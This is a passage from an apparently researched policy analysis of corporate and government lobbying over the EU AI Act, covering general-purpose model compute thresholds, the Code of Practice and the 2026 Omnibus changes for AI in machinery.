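A proposal, a burst of meetings and a deletion followed one another within about six weeks, which puts the case on the middle step, "match with timing or access". There is little record of what the lobbyists said. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's staff argued for voluntary commitments.

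Another possible explanation is the politics inside Parliament. The EPP, Renew and the ECR had opposed a general high-risk label since 2022, so the rapporteurs would have struggled to find a majority for it. The new duties gave supporters of regulation something in exchange. Tudorache told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that he was "positively surprised" at how easily the groups had agreed on the text about these models.

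### Whether OpenAI "got what they asked for"

OpenAI's lobbying became public in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME magazine had obtained from the Commission. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the Act would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent its seven-page white paper to Commission and Council officials.

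The company argued that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It described its safeguards at length, saying that it reviewed customers who signed up, monitored how they used the model, and would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. It then made four main requests.

| Request | Later texts |
|---|---|
| Delete the Annex III entry on text and deepfakes that appear authentic | Deleted in Parliament's position; not in the final Act |
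| Replace the misuse clause in Article 4c | The general approach kept the clause; Parliament and the final Act dropped the whole article |
| Exempt safety updates from a new conformity assessment | No such exemption in the final Act, though changes planned in the original assessment do not require a new one |
| Limit the education and employment entries to systems with a material effect on people | Partly met, in different words |

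Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the white paper for TIME, concluded that "they got what they asked for." This is true of the Annex III entry. OpenAI had argued that the entry would make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E high-risk merely because they were "theoretically capable" of producing the listed content, and that the Act's transparency duties were enough.

Although the white paper's position matches the outcome, the paper is unlikely to have caused the deletion. The entry was Parliament's, but the paper's known recipients worked for the Commission and the Council, and the rapporteurs were still promoting the label six months later. OpenAI's meetings with members of Parliament in March 2023 are a more likely route of influence.

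The company did not get its version of Article 4c. It had rightly objected that the misuse clause would reward developers for turning "a blind eye", since a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to expect any. The company's proposed replacement would have kept the exemption for a developer that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures". But a developer could have remained exempt even with proof that customers were using its model to reject job applicants, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the company's position as "trust us to self-regulate".

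OpenAI wanted to keep two employment and education uses of its models off the high-risk list: drafting job descriptions and writing exam questions that a teacher then edits. Leufer said that an exemption added later "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final entry on recruitment also refers to placing "targeted job advertisements", where the 2021 proposal had "advertising vacancies", so it no longer seems to cover help with drafting an advert. But this also counts only as a match between OpenAI's request and the final text, because Poland had asked for a similar limit in 2021 and OpenAI's suggested wording does not appear in the Act.

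OpenAI told TIME it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers" to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that the draft law had "evolved substantially" since. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, continued to engage with policymakers, and had supported the late addition of a separate category for foundation models. The text that Perrigo described as final was only Parliament's negotiating position, and the duties for foundation models had not been settled when the trilogue began.

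## Foundation models and the computing threshold for systemic risk

Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 text imposed duties on developers of foundation models, regardless of how their customers used the models. Parliament took its definition of these models largely from researchers at Stanford University. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, developers had to address "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to control the quality of their training data and write extensive documentation. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, had to disclose that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

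Article 28b set no minimum size, so a start-up with one small language model would have had to do the same risk analysis as Google. In late June, 150 European companies signed an open letter against it, warning of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the United States. Three people initiated the letter: Cédric O of Mistral, the chairman of Airbus, and a partner in a technology investment fund. Many European industrial firms use such models without training them and would have received the documentation that the article required, so the letter did not reflect all of their interests.

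A Stanford study found that existing developers met few of Parliament's requirements and disclosed least about copyrighted data and energy use. This partly supports both sides, because a developer can easily record where its data came from but may be unable to say which of several billion web pages are under copyright.

### From one tier to two

In October 2023, Spain's Council presidency proposed a top tier of "very capable foundation models", whose abilities exceeded the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Their developers would face regular outside vetting and independent audits. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier.

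France, Germany and Italy then rejected any binding rules for foundation models. They announced this at a Council working party on 9 November, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University by Wang (2025). Parliament's negotiators walked out of a later meeting over the issue. In a joint non-paper, the three governments proposed voluntary codes of conduct and "model cards", short standard descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails.

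| Text or proposal | Models with legal duties | Test for the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | No top tier |
| Spanish presidency's plan, October 2023 | All foundation models, with more duties for the top tier | Capabilities beyond the state of the art |
| French, German and Italian non-paper, November 2023 | None | No top tier |
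| Compromise text, 20 November 2023 | General-purpose models, with more duties for "high-impact" ones | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| AI Act, June 2024 | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models |

The three governments lost on their main demand, because the Act imposes binding duties on both tiers. Negotiators also lowered the threshold tenfold in the last trilogue, which brought more models into the top tier. But the compromise text included the model cards the governments wanted, and the final Act requires only top-tier developers to assess and reduce risks, a duty that Article 28b would have imposed on all developers.

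### What American companies and their government asked for

Google wrote to governments in early September that the Act should cover only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". In October it asked negotiators to reject the top tier. It compared the plan to studying how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is misleading, because models in the top tier must undergo tests.

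Microsoft accepted the tiers. In a paper of 13 October, written before the plan was public, it asked legislators to regulate only the most capable models. According to Wang, it also recommended in the paper a computing threshold to separate these "advanced" models from the rest. Five weeks later the compromise text contained such a threshold, so the case falls on the middle step, match with timing or access. Another plausible source for the threshold is the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October, which required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the compromise.

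The US government sent European policymakers a second non-paper in August 2023, with suggested edits to the text. One edit would have required the outside experts examining foundation models to be "sufficiently" rather than fully independent.

| Request during the trilogue | Who made it | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties only above a computing threshold | Microsoft | Yes |
| No top tier | Google | No |
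| No compulsory role for independent experts | Microsoft; the US government wanted a looser test of independence | Yes, developers may test internally |
| No summary of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta | No, the summary covers all training content |
| "Energy efficiency" instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Mostly, the documentation covers energy use |
| Transparency duties only for images, audio and video | Microsoft; Google wanted them only for deepfakes | No, they also cover text and chatbots |
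| No duties for models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Partly |

The copyright result is the most striking because three of the largest companies asked for the same deletion and did not get it. The Act's version is easier to apply than Parliament's because a developer can summarise all its sources without first working out which are under copyright.

The Act exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But a company that runs a finished model inside its own business may still have duties, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

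### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral raised €105 million within about a month of its founding in April 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, little more than two months after the company was founded. President Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state "make an announcement based on that the next week". His account shows remarkable access, but it dates from June 2023 and does not mention the AI Act.

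As a minister, O told a conference in 2022, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", but a year later he wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, as did representatives of Google and Meta. According to the observatory, France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues. The observatory does not identify a meeting at which he broke that restriction.

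Aleph Alpha's founder attended the German cabinet's retreat in August 2023, during a series of meetings between the company and ministers. The company's lobby papers argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. By November, the German government held the same position.

Both cases reach the middle step, because the companies had unusual access and their governments then argued for what the companies wanted. But the governments also had their own reasons. In April 2023, before the series of meetings, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the media attention. France wanted a national competitor to ChatGPT and would probably have resisted costly rules for its developers regardless of who lobbied it.

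Wang gives these two small companies more credit for the compromise than the American ones. The thesis tests three explanations for their success:

- **Exclusive access.** Wang accepts this, because both start-ups could speak directly to their own heads of government.
- **Different arguments.** Wang rejects this, because large and small companies all warned about European competitiveness and all used both private meetings and the press.
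- **Greater credibility.** Wang accepts this more tentatively. Politicians could treat a local start-up as speaking for Europe, while they suspected Google of defending its market position.

The third explanation is persuasive. A minister can present a request from a French start-up as a matter of national interest, but would struggle to do the same for Google. The evidence on access is weaker. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, but such records are generally scarce, and the Swedish files show that Google, Microsoft and Meta all wrote to at least one government. The thesis also describes Parliament as unmoved by American lobbying before June 2023, although Parliament had just dropped the high-risk label that these companies opposed.

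Corporate Europe Observatory agrees that the start-ups were decisive, but argues that they did the large companies' "dirty work". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The two companies' recorded positions make this doubtful. Microsoft had proposed stricter duties for advanced models, while France, where Mistral is based, tried to prevent any binding duties. Microsoft would have benefited if France had succeeded, but that does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign.

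Mistral and Aleph Alpha were both content with the final Act. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called it "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder praised improvements "on the finish line". But Mensch had opposed disclosing training data, and the Act requires a summary of it.

### What counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality". A language model that translates, summarises and writes code meets this requirement, but a program that only plays chess does not, however well it plays.

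Such a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole of training, not the number per second.

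Outsiders can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

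Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24

This is about a fifth below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Both results match the estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Alibaba's model would have exceeded the threshold if the company had trained it on about 23 trillion tokens, 27% more than it used. That much extra text would be unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous.

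The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate the total training computation before training begins, so the duties can apply before the model reaches the public. Tests of dangerous abilities require a working model, and companies can dispute which tests matter. But computation is only a proxy for a model's abilities. Developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, and some newer models gain much of their ability by calculating for longer when they answer a question, which does not count as training.

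A model's training computation can also be hard for outsiders to check. When a developer publishes too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which wrongly places the model above the threshold. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what developers report.

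### Designation and exemption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer may argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, by contrast, a provider can rely on its own conclusion that its system is not high-risk.

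The Commission can also place a model in the top tier even if it falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* shows that the Commission can designate a model that a developer failed to report. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

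These powers became much more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. It can now inspect models, restrict their market access and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act gives no number for the lower tier, so a developer could not tell from the law alone whether a small language model was "general-purpose". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with more computation than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video, but not if it does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

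In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. A small company that adapts Llama to rank job applicants will use a tiny fraction of that, so it does not take on Meta's duties for the model, though it still has the duties for its own high-risk system.

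The one-third rule protects small companies from work they could not do, but it can miss dangerous modifications. Removing a model's safety training may take very little computation, and the rule would not then make the person who did it a provider.

To help prepare the guidelines, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, assembled a pool of outside experts who wrote six reports, including one on computing thresholds and one on categorising modified models (JRC, 2025). The Commission also held a public consultation. No published document appears to connect either figure to a particular company's request, so the guidelines do not reach even the lowest step of the scale.

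### The Code of Practice

The record is much fuller for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission started drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

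*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes two classes of participants. Model developers attended their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other organisations, about 350, mostly submitted written questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

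Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but the separate workshops gave developers a better chance to explain their objections.

The observatory's best evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for that assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The shared wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that the drafters copied from them, and the companies' papers went to member states. The case therefore belongs on the middle step.

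The drafters may also have had a legal reason for the change. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a small model can discriminate just as badly as a large one. But the Act also lists harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, so it did not require the change. The final Code requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

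The copyright rules changed in the same direction. The second draft required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier rules reversed the burden of proof. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the final Code contains five copyright measures, including one on respecting website owners' objections to the collection of their content.

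The watchdogs also criticised the consultants who helped run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

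The Commission denied any "structural favouring", and its spokesperson told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers alone. A better defence would be that drafters needed technical information from the companies that would use the Code, and that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Even so, other participants should have received minutes of those workshops, and sources say they did not. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical.

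In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. Two months later, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. The companies' threats not to sign had given them leverage, since a voluntary code without the largest developers would have achieved little. Still, the Code generally requires independent outside experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, although Microsoft had kept such a requirement out of the Act.

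The Code is likely to remain important for some time. By October 2026 the European Commission had not asked for formal technical standards on general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the Code instead. Following the Code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. This later estimate contradicts Corporate Europe Observatory's March 2024 statement that GPT-4 was the only model above it.

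Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations and cannot rule out another 22. Its list ends with releases from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be considerably higher. In April 2026, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions reported only 12, citing Epoch AI's database, but that conflicts with Epoch AI's list. The Act requires the Commission to publish an official list and keep it up to date.

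The threshold was meant to single out a handful of exceptional models but now covers many ordinary commercial ones. The Commission can change it through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's drafting groups, also supports a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

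Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, would remain above the threshold if it were raised to 10^26, the figure in the November 2023 compromise. Two of Mistral's models, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, would leave the top tier. France therefore has the same commercial interest in the threshold as it had in 2023.

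Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would not relieve the largest developers for long. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Any fixed threshold will become outdated. Regular increases would keep the top tier small, but they would also remove older models that are no less dangerous than before. The Commission could still designate individual models below the new threshold, but that process would be slower and would give each developer another decision to contest.

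## AI in machinery and other regulated products

An AI system that detects people and brakes a forklift before it hits them can be high-risk under Article 6(1), even though Annex III does not list it. To qualify, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by an EU product safety law, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it is sold.

### Section A and Section B of Annex I

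Annex I sorts the product laws into two sections. In 2024, Section A contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contained eight, on road vehicles, tractors, ships, trains and aviation.

For a Section A product, the AI Act applies directly alongside the product law. The manufacturer must meet the high-risk requirements, and the product's assessment also covers them.

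Most of the AI Act does not apply to Section B products. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles in force for them. The AI may still be classified as high-risk, but that classification imposes no duties by itself. The Commission has to write matching requirements into each sector's own law, which is expected to happen "in due course", according to a recital. Moving a product law from Section A to Section B therefore replaces duties already written into the Act with ones the Commission has yet to write.

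### From the first letters to the Official Journal

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in applying the Act. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) urged the Commission to exclude Annex I, which would leave industrial AI to sector law, and to extend the deadlines for both high-risk routes by at least 24 months.

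The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 offered a shorter delay and no exclusion. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, the proposal moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products. Its title, as given in a European Parliament summary, named only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law as laws to amend, and the Machinery Regulation was added later.

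Industry lobbying continued in February 2026, when Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) called on legislators to adopt the delay separately and quickly, and to build the AI Act's duties into sector law. On 12 March, 48 business associations repeated both requests in DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The signatories included MedTech Europe and COCIR for medical technology, CECIMO for machine tools, and the German electrical industry association ZVEI. They wanted legislators to move sectors with existing product safety laws from Section A to Section B.

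The next day, the Council adopted a position broadly in line with the Commission's proposal. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the legal news site Conventus Law. Both accepted the delay, but only Parliament wanted to move the product laws to Section B.

In April, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, stood alongside Siemens executives at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, and called for freeing industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket", according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. But by 23 April the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports.

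The trilogue of 28 April broke down at around two in the morning. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* gives Parliament's demand to move the product laws as the likely cause. Both sides wanted to delay the duties for Annex III uses, but the breakdown put that delay at risk because the duties would start on 2 August unless a new law was in force by then. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that European companies which "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos".

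On 7 May the negotiators agreed to move machinery to Section B and leave the other eleven laws in Section A. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk route | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
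| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law also clarified that if a manufacturer lawfully sells a single unit of a product, such as a medical scanner, before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch new models shortly before the deadline.

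### The argument about double regulation

The 48 associations complained of "a double or even triple layer of regulation". A company making an AI-enabled medical device would have to document the same product under two laws whose requirements might conflict. The associations cited the Commission's original estimate that a high-risk system could cost a small or medium-sized firm up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. A later study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute put the initial cost at €600,000, including staff and certification.

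Both figures estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of duplication. Part of that cost is for work that product law may not require, such as checking whether training data are representative. The Act already allowed manufacturers to include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management systems, and made the AI requirements part of the product's normal conformity assessment. The complaint about duplication is stronger where the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation use the same term differently. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government asked for consistent terms across the two laws.

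The chief executives of Siemens and SAP, Roland Busch and Christian Klein, signed an appeal against overlapping hurdles and "bureaucratic double structures", according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies, replied that uniform rules for high-risk AI across products were the core of the Act. Its members earn money from such testing, but its argument is reasonable, because if each sector writes its own AI rules, a company that sells the same camera software for lifts and forklifts may have to meet two sets of rules.

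In its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), ZVEI argued that interpretations could already diverge because many national authorities share product supervision, and that the Section B approach "already works" for vehicles and aviation. It also said that the AI Act was hard to apply to Section A products because harmonised standards were largely missing and there were too few notified bodies.

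The claim about vehicles and aviation is overstated. The Omnibus had to correct the aviation law so that future rules would take full account of the AI Act's requirements, and according to its recitals, those requirements have yet to be transferred into Section B laws. Standards were indeed lacking, but that is a better reason for a delay than for a permanent move. Standards for AI in machinery are also missing under the Machinery Regulation, so the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime.

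Legislators also tried to ease the shortage of notified bodies by allowing those already approved under a Section A law to assess AI in products covered by that law, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

### What counts as a safety component

The 2021 proposal and the 2024 Act defined a safety component in nearly the same words. A component could qualify because of its function or because of what happens when it fails. In spring 2026 the Cypriot Council presidency drafted a narrower definition, and the German machinery builders' association VDMA suggested narrowing it further.

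| Text | Test of function | Test of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, June 2024 | It "fulfils a safety function", a term the Act left undefined | Its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property" |
| Presidency draft, spring 2026 | Its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people | Its failure endangers people |
| VDMA's suggestion | As in the draft, but only if the product can work without it or a normal component could replace it | As in the draft |
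| AI Act as amended, July 2026 | Its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property | As in 2024 |

The amended Act adds three paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, AI "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of matters such as convenience, automation, performance or quality control is not a safety component. Under paragraph 1b, any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" still counts as one.

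Under the new definition, a camera that looks for scratches in the paint of a new forklift is not a safety component, because a missed scratch hurts nobody. A camera that checks the welds on the lifting forks probably is, even though both do quality control. Software that adjusts the truck's speed to save energy is also a safety component if a fault could make the truck accelerate towards someone. Because the new definition still covers systems whose failure could endanger people, it probably excludes fewer systems than its opponents feared.

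One of those opponents, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The example appears in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, where the ETUC warns that a narrower definition could leave such a braking system outside the high-risk category. The adopted definition still covers the system, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience for drivers, because it exists to prevent collisions and its failure can injure people.

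VDMA's wording would have created more doubt. A forklift with a driver still works without automatic braking, so the braking system would have passed the function test. In a driverless forklift, one AI system might both steer the truck and brake for people. The truck cannot work without that system, so its manufacturer could have argued that the system had no safety function. The failure test would probably still have applied.

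Under paragraph 1c, the AI in a product is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if the product needs outside assessment only because, for example, it might interfere with radio signals without endangering anyone. This helps makers of connected radio equipment, whom the 48 associations had mentioned.

### The forklift after the move to Section B

The move to Section B affects the braking system more than the definition does. The Omnibus deletes the older Machinery Directive, which was the first entry in Section A, and adds the 2023 Machinery Regulation to Section B as point 21. The official text does not contain the exception reported by The Next Web, which wrote that AI in machinery would leave the AI Act "unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety". The braking system is still nominally high-risk, but the AI Act's duties no longer apply to it.

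A new paragraph in the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI by delegated act, with "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The aviation law is weaker, because it only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

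Machinery loses no protection compared with other products in the period until August 2028, which the ETUC calls a "two-year limbo", because the high-risk duties for medical devices and toys do not start before then either. It could lose protection afterwards if the Commission's rules are late, since the AI Act's duties will not apply to a forklift as a fallback, whereas they will apply automatically to a surgical robot. The ETUC has a stronger argument when it says that standards cannot replace the missing rules, since they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

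The employer's duties may also disappear. Under the AI Act, a company using the forklift in its warehouse would have been a deployer, and Article 26 would have required it to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell workers before using it. Article 26 is not among the articles that the Commission must carry over, and the Commission's new power concerns the safety requirements for machines. General workplace safety law still applies, but it was not written for AI. A safety representative investigating the ETUC's near-miss could ask for the manufacturer's documentation, but the AI Act would not require the warehouse to have kept the logs.

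Köver reports that the European consumer federation BEUC also objected to the exemption for machinery because people could be hurt when such products fail. Machinery law covers some consumer products too, including lawnmowers.

### The Commission's power to limit the Act

AI in the products that stayed in Section A is still subject to the Act, but a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific duties where product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which contain most of a provider's duties, but it must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

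If the law on medical devices already required manufacturers to manage every risk that Article 9 of the AI Act covers, the Commission could decide that compliance with the medical law was enough. It could not do the same for the AI Act's rules on training data unless the medical law had equally protective rules on data.

According to Köver, BEUC fears that the Commission could now deregulate further by taking more AI systems out of the Act without new legislation. The final text gives the Commission a somewhat narrower power, to limit particular duties through delegated acts that Parliament or the Council can block. However, the Commission makes the first judgement about which protections are equivalent, and it must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. The medical technology associations that failed to move their sector to Section B therefore have about a year to seek a similar result by arguing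 for limits on individual duties.

VDMA objected to an earlier plan to use implementing acts, which governments can hardly stop, and said delegated acts would be better. The legislators chose delegated acts. Parliament usually prefers these too, because it can veto them, so the legislators might have made the same choice without VDMA's request.

Writing for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", since the EU mainly gave itself more time. The changes are largely cosmetic for a company selling a CV sorter, which has 16 more months to prepare for almost the same duties. They are also partly cosmetic for medical devices, at least until the Commission uses its new power. They are substantive for machinery, where the manufacturer's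 duties now depend on rules that do not exist yet and the employer's duties may not return.

### Industrial lobbying and the Siemens chair

Industry had requested a delay, though this one was shorter than the 24 months that BDI and Bitkom wanted. The delay can be explained largely without lobbying, because the standards were late and all three institutions supported a postponement.

The machinery exemption belongs on the middle step of the scale, "match with timing or access". Parliament adopted its position two weeks after the joint statement, and Merz publicly argued industry's case during the trilogue. The result also matches the German machinery builders' position more closely than anyone else's. VDMA had insisted that "at least" the Machinery Regulation should move to Section B, and that was the only law moved. However, Germany's government had its own reasons to protect one of the country's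 largest industries. The recital justifies the exemption by the "specific nature of machinery", which does not explain why other sectors were treated differently.

No published minutes or copied sentence connect the exemption to a particular company. The amended Act and VDMA's paper contain almost identical sentences on a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure, but VDMA was commenting on the presidency's draft, which is probably where the wording came from. The amended Act does not include VDMA's own proposed addition to the definition of a safety component. In its entry in the German lobby register, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act* (2026), Siemens states only that it wants an innovation-friendly and business-friendly implementation of the Act.

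On 3 June 2026, almost four weeks after the deal and 13 days before Parliament's final vote, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens' supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Haeck (2026) wrote in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had "helped secure a rollback" of the rules. Van Sparrentak said of the industry, "They fought hard against AI rules for themselves", and complained that it would now help decide how Europe uses AI.

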